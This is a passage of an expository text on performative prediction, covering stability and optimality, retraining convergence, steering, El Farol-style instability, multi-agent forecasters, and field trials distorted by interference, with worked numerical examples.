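The same thing can happen when an institution uses a statistical model to make decisions. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of such cases. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data after the model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data it leads to:

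$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the model itself produced:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The optimality condition accounts for how people would react to each alternative model, as policy regret does, while the stability condition holds their reaction fixed, as external regret does. Finding an optimal model is a leader–follower problem in which the institution publishes a model and the population responds.

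Institutions often deal with changing data by retraining, which means fitting the model again to the latest data. A stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The constant ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the parameters, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least curvature the loss can have. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

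For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. Suppose an analyst publishes a forecast of a product's sales growth, and shops stock more of the product when the forecast is higher. Average growth, in per cent, is 10 plus half the forecast. If the analyst starts at 0 and always publishes the average growth that followed the last forecast, the forecasts approach 20, where the forecast and the average agree. The other rows show what happens if the response factor is 1.2 or −1.2 instead of 0.5:

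| Response factor | Successive forecasts | Stable forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8 … | 20 |
| 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 … | −50 |
| −1.2 | 0, 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9 … | 4.5 |

All three cases have a stable forecast, but in the last two every retraining moves the forecast further from it. A factor of −1.2 might arise if high forecasts attracted competitors. The analyst could then fix the problem by moving only halfway towards the latest average each time, which gives forecasts of 0, 5, 4.5 and 4.55. With a factor of 1.2, smaller steps only slow the growth of the forecasts.

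### Why the best forecast can look wrong

Return to the factor of 0.5, and suppose a higher forecast also makes growth less predictable, so that the variance equals the forecast. The expected squared error of a forecast θ is then

$$\left(10-\tfrac{1}{2}\theta\right)^2+\theta.$$

At the stable forecast of 20, the error is 20, all of it due to the variance. A forecast of 18 gives the lowest error, 19. Average growth is then 19, so the best forecast is 1 too low on average. An analyst who keeps retraining will correct this apparent mistake, publish 19 and then 19.5, and end up back at 20.

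Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk. Learning means fitting the existing data better, and steering means moving the population to where the model's loss is lower. When the analyst changes the forecast from 20 to 18, the squared error on the existing data rises from 20 to 24. The data then shift in response to the new forecast and the error falls to 19, so the whole gain comes from steering.

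Steering can also favour exaggerated forecasts. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, there are two kinds of people, and the chance of an outcome for each kind moves towards the forecast. Suppose the chance for the first kind is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%, and the second kind is the mirror image. The stable forecast for the first kind is 75%, at which 75% of them have the outcome. But the squared error is lowest at a forecast of 83%, at which 77% have it. The general reason, given in a comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, is that a forecaster can score better by making the outcome more predictable as well as by being more accurate.

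Low error is therefore a questionable goal when the forecaster has influence. The forecast of 18 slightly reduces the error but also reduces the product's growth from 20% to 19%.

### When no single forecast is stable

If the owner of El Farol publishes last week's attendance as this week's forecast, and everyone believes it, attendance alternates between 0 and 100, and no forecast is stable. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that similar jumps occur whenever institutions act on a cut-off, for example when schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a set level. Even when a stable model exists, finding it can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium if people respond strongly enough.

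Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the forecaster randomise. They run a no-regret learner for T rounds and pick one of the models it produced at random. On the data that these models led to, no fixed model beats the mixture's average loss by more than the learner's external regret per round, so the mixture becomes stable as that regret goes to zero. The proof makes no assumption about how people react to a model, and it extends to several forecasters and to populations that remember earlier models.

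The owner of El Farol could publish the average of all past attendance as each week's forecast. Soon the forecast would be just below 60 in about 60% of weeks, and all 100 people would come. In the other weeks it would be just above 60, and nobody would come. Always publishing 60 would have had about the same error on the same attendance figures, so this mixture of forecasts is nearly stable, even though every forecast is wrong by about 40 or more. Like low external regret, stability only compares forecasts on the attendance figures that occurred, so it does not show that the forecasts are accurate.

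Perdomo shows something similar for calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. He proves that when forecasts affect only outcomes, and not the information the forecaster uses, a forecaster can always efficiently find randomised forecasts that pass a chosen set of calibration tests. But these forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose students are so impressionable that each passes an exam with exactly the probability the school publishes. If the school publishes 50% for everyone, about half of them pass and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish the students who will pass from those who will fail. Publishing 100% for everyone would make all of them pass, and the forecasts would have no error.

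### Several forecasters and one population

Forecasters can destabilise a population together even if each would be harmless alone. Suppose average growth is 10 plus 0.6 times the sum of two analysts' forecasts. If one analyst's forecast stays fixed, the other's converges with retraining, because each change in that forecast moves growth by only 0.6 times as much. If both start at 0 and retrain at the same time, their forecasts stay equal, and each change in the shared forecast moves growth by 1.2 times as much, so the forecasts grow without limit.

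In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study several agents who predict the same outcome. Under certain conditions, their forecasts become stable and optimal. If the agents change their models too quickly, the forecasts can become chaotic, much as fast learning can lead to chaos in the games described earlier.

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, compare two kinds of equilibrium between competing forecasters. In a stable equilibrium, each model is the best fit to the current data, whereas in a Nash equilibrium, each model is the best choice even after accounting for how the population would react to a different one. Repeated retraining reaches a stable equilibrium under mild assumptions. Narang and colleagues consider Nash equilibria more informative but can find them efficiently only in games with a special structure.

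### Trials that mispredict the effect on everyone

A platform can measure its influence by changing what some users see. *Performative Power* (2022) uses figures from a 2015 study of search advertising. An ad in the second slot got about 23 clicks per 1,000 displays, and moving it to the first slot added 4.8, an increase of 21%. The platform can therefore steer a substantial number of clicks by choosing the ad order. But it could not raise every advertiser's clicks by 21%, because moving one ad up pushes another down.

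Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a measured effect carries over to all users only if users do not affect each other. Drivers do. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of the fastest route, which can become wrong because many drivers follow it. Suppose 1,000 drivers use a main road that takes 10 minutes, plus 1 minute for every 25 cars. A side road takes 20 minutes plus the same allowance for traffic, and a navigation app starts sending drivers there:

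| Drivers sent to the side road | Time on the side road | Time on the main road | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 | 50 |
| 25 | 21 | 49 | 48.3 |
| 200 | 28 | 42 | 39.2 |
| 375 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 60 | – | 60 |

In a trial, an app sends 25 drivers to a side road, and they arrive 28 minutes sooner than the rest. If the app then sends everyone to the side road, each trip takes 10 minutes longer than before the trial. The trial's result was accurate, but only for a side road that was almost empty.

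Comparing the two groups can also understate a benefit. When 200 drivers take the side road, they arrive 14 minutes sooner than drivers on the main road. But the side-road drivers save 22 minutes compared with before, and the main-road drivers save 8 because their road is less busy. The comparison leaves out the 8 minutes that both groups gained.

*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) discusses an employment service that predicts who will be out of work for a long time and is more likely to offer those people training. If the training works, the prediction becomes less accurate. Suppose 100 people are looking for work and there are 40 vacancies. If the service trains ten people and eight of them find jobs, training appears to double their chances. But if it trains all 100 and the number of vacancies stays the same, only 40 can find jobs.

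*Performative Learning Theory* also proposes using the share of sampled drivers who changed their route to estimate how strongly a whole area responds to route predictions. If 200 of 1,000 sampled drivers changed route, the estimate is 20%. This is reasonable if the sampled drivers received the predictions under the same conditions as everyone else. If no one else received them, the sampled drivers found emptier roads than they would after a full launch, and more of them may have kept to the new route.

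One remedy is to run the trial in whole towns and vary the share of people treated. In the driving example, towns with shares of 2.5%, 37.5% and 100% would have average times of 48.3, 35 and 60 minutes, so researchers would see the harm from sending everyone to the side road before the app did so everywhere. The towns must be far enough apart not to share traffic, and the trial must last long enough for people to adjust.
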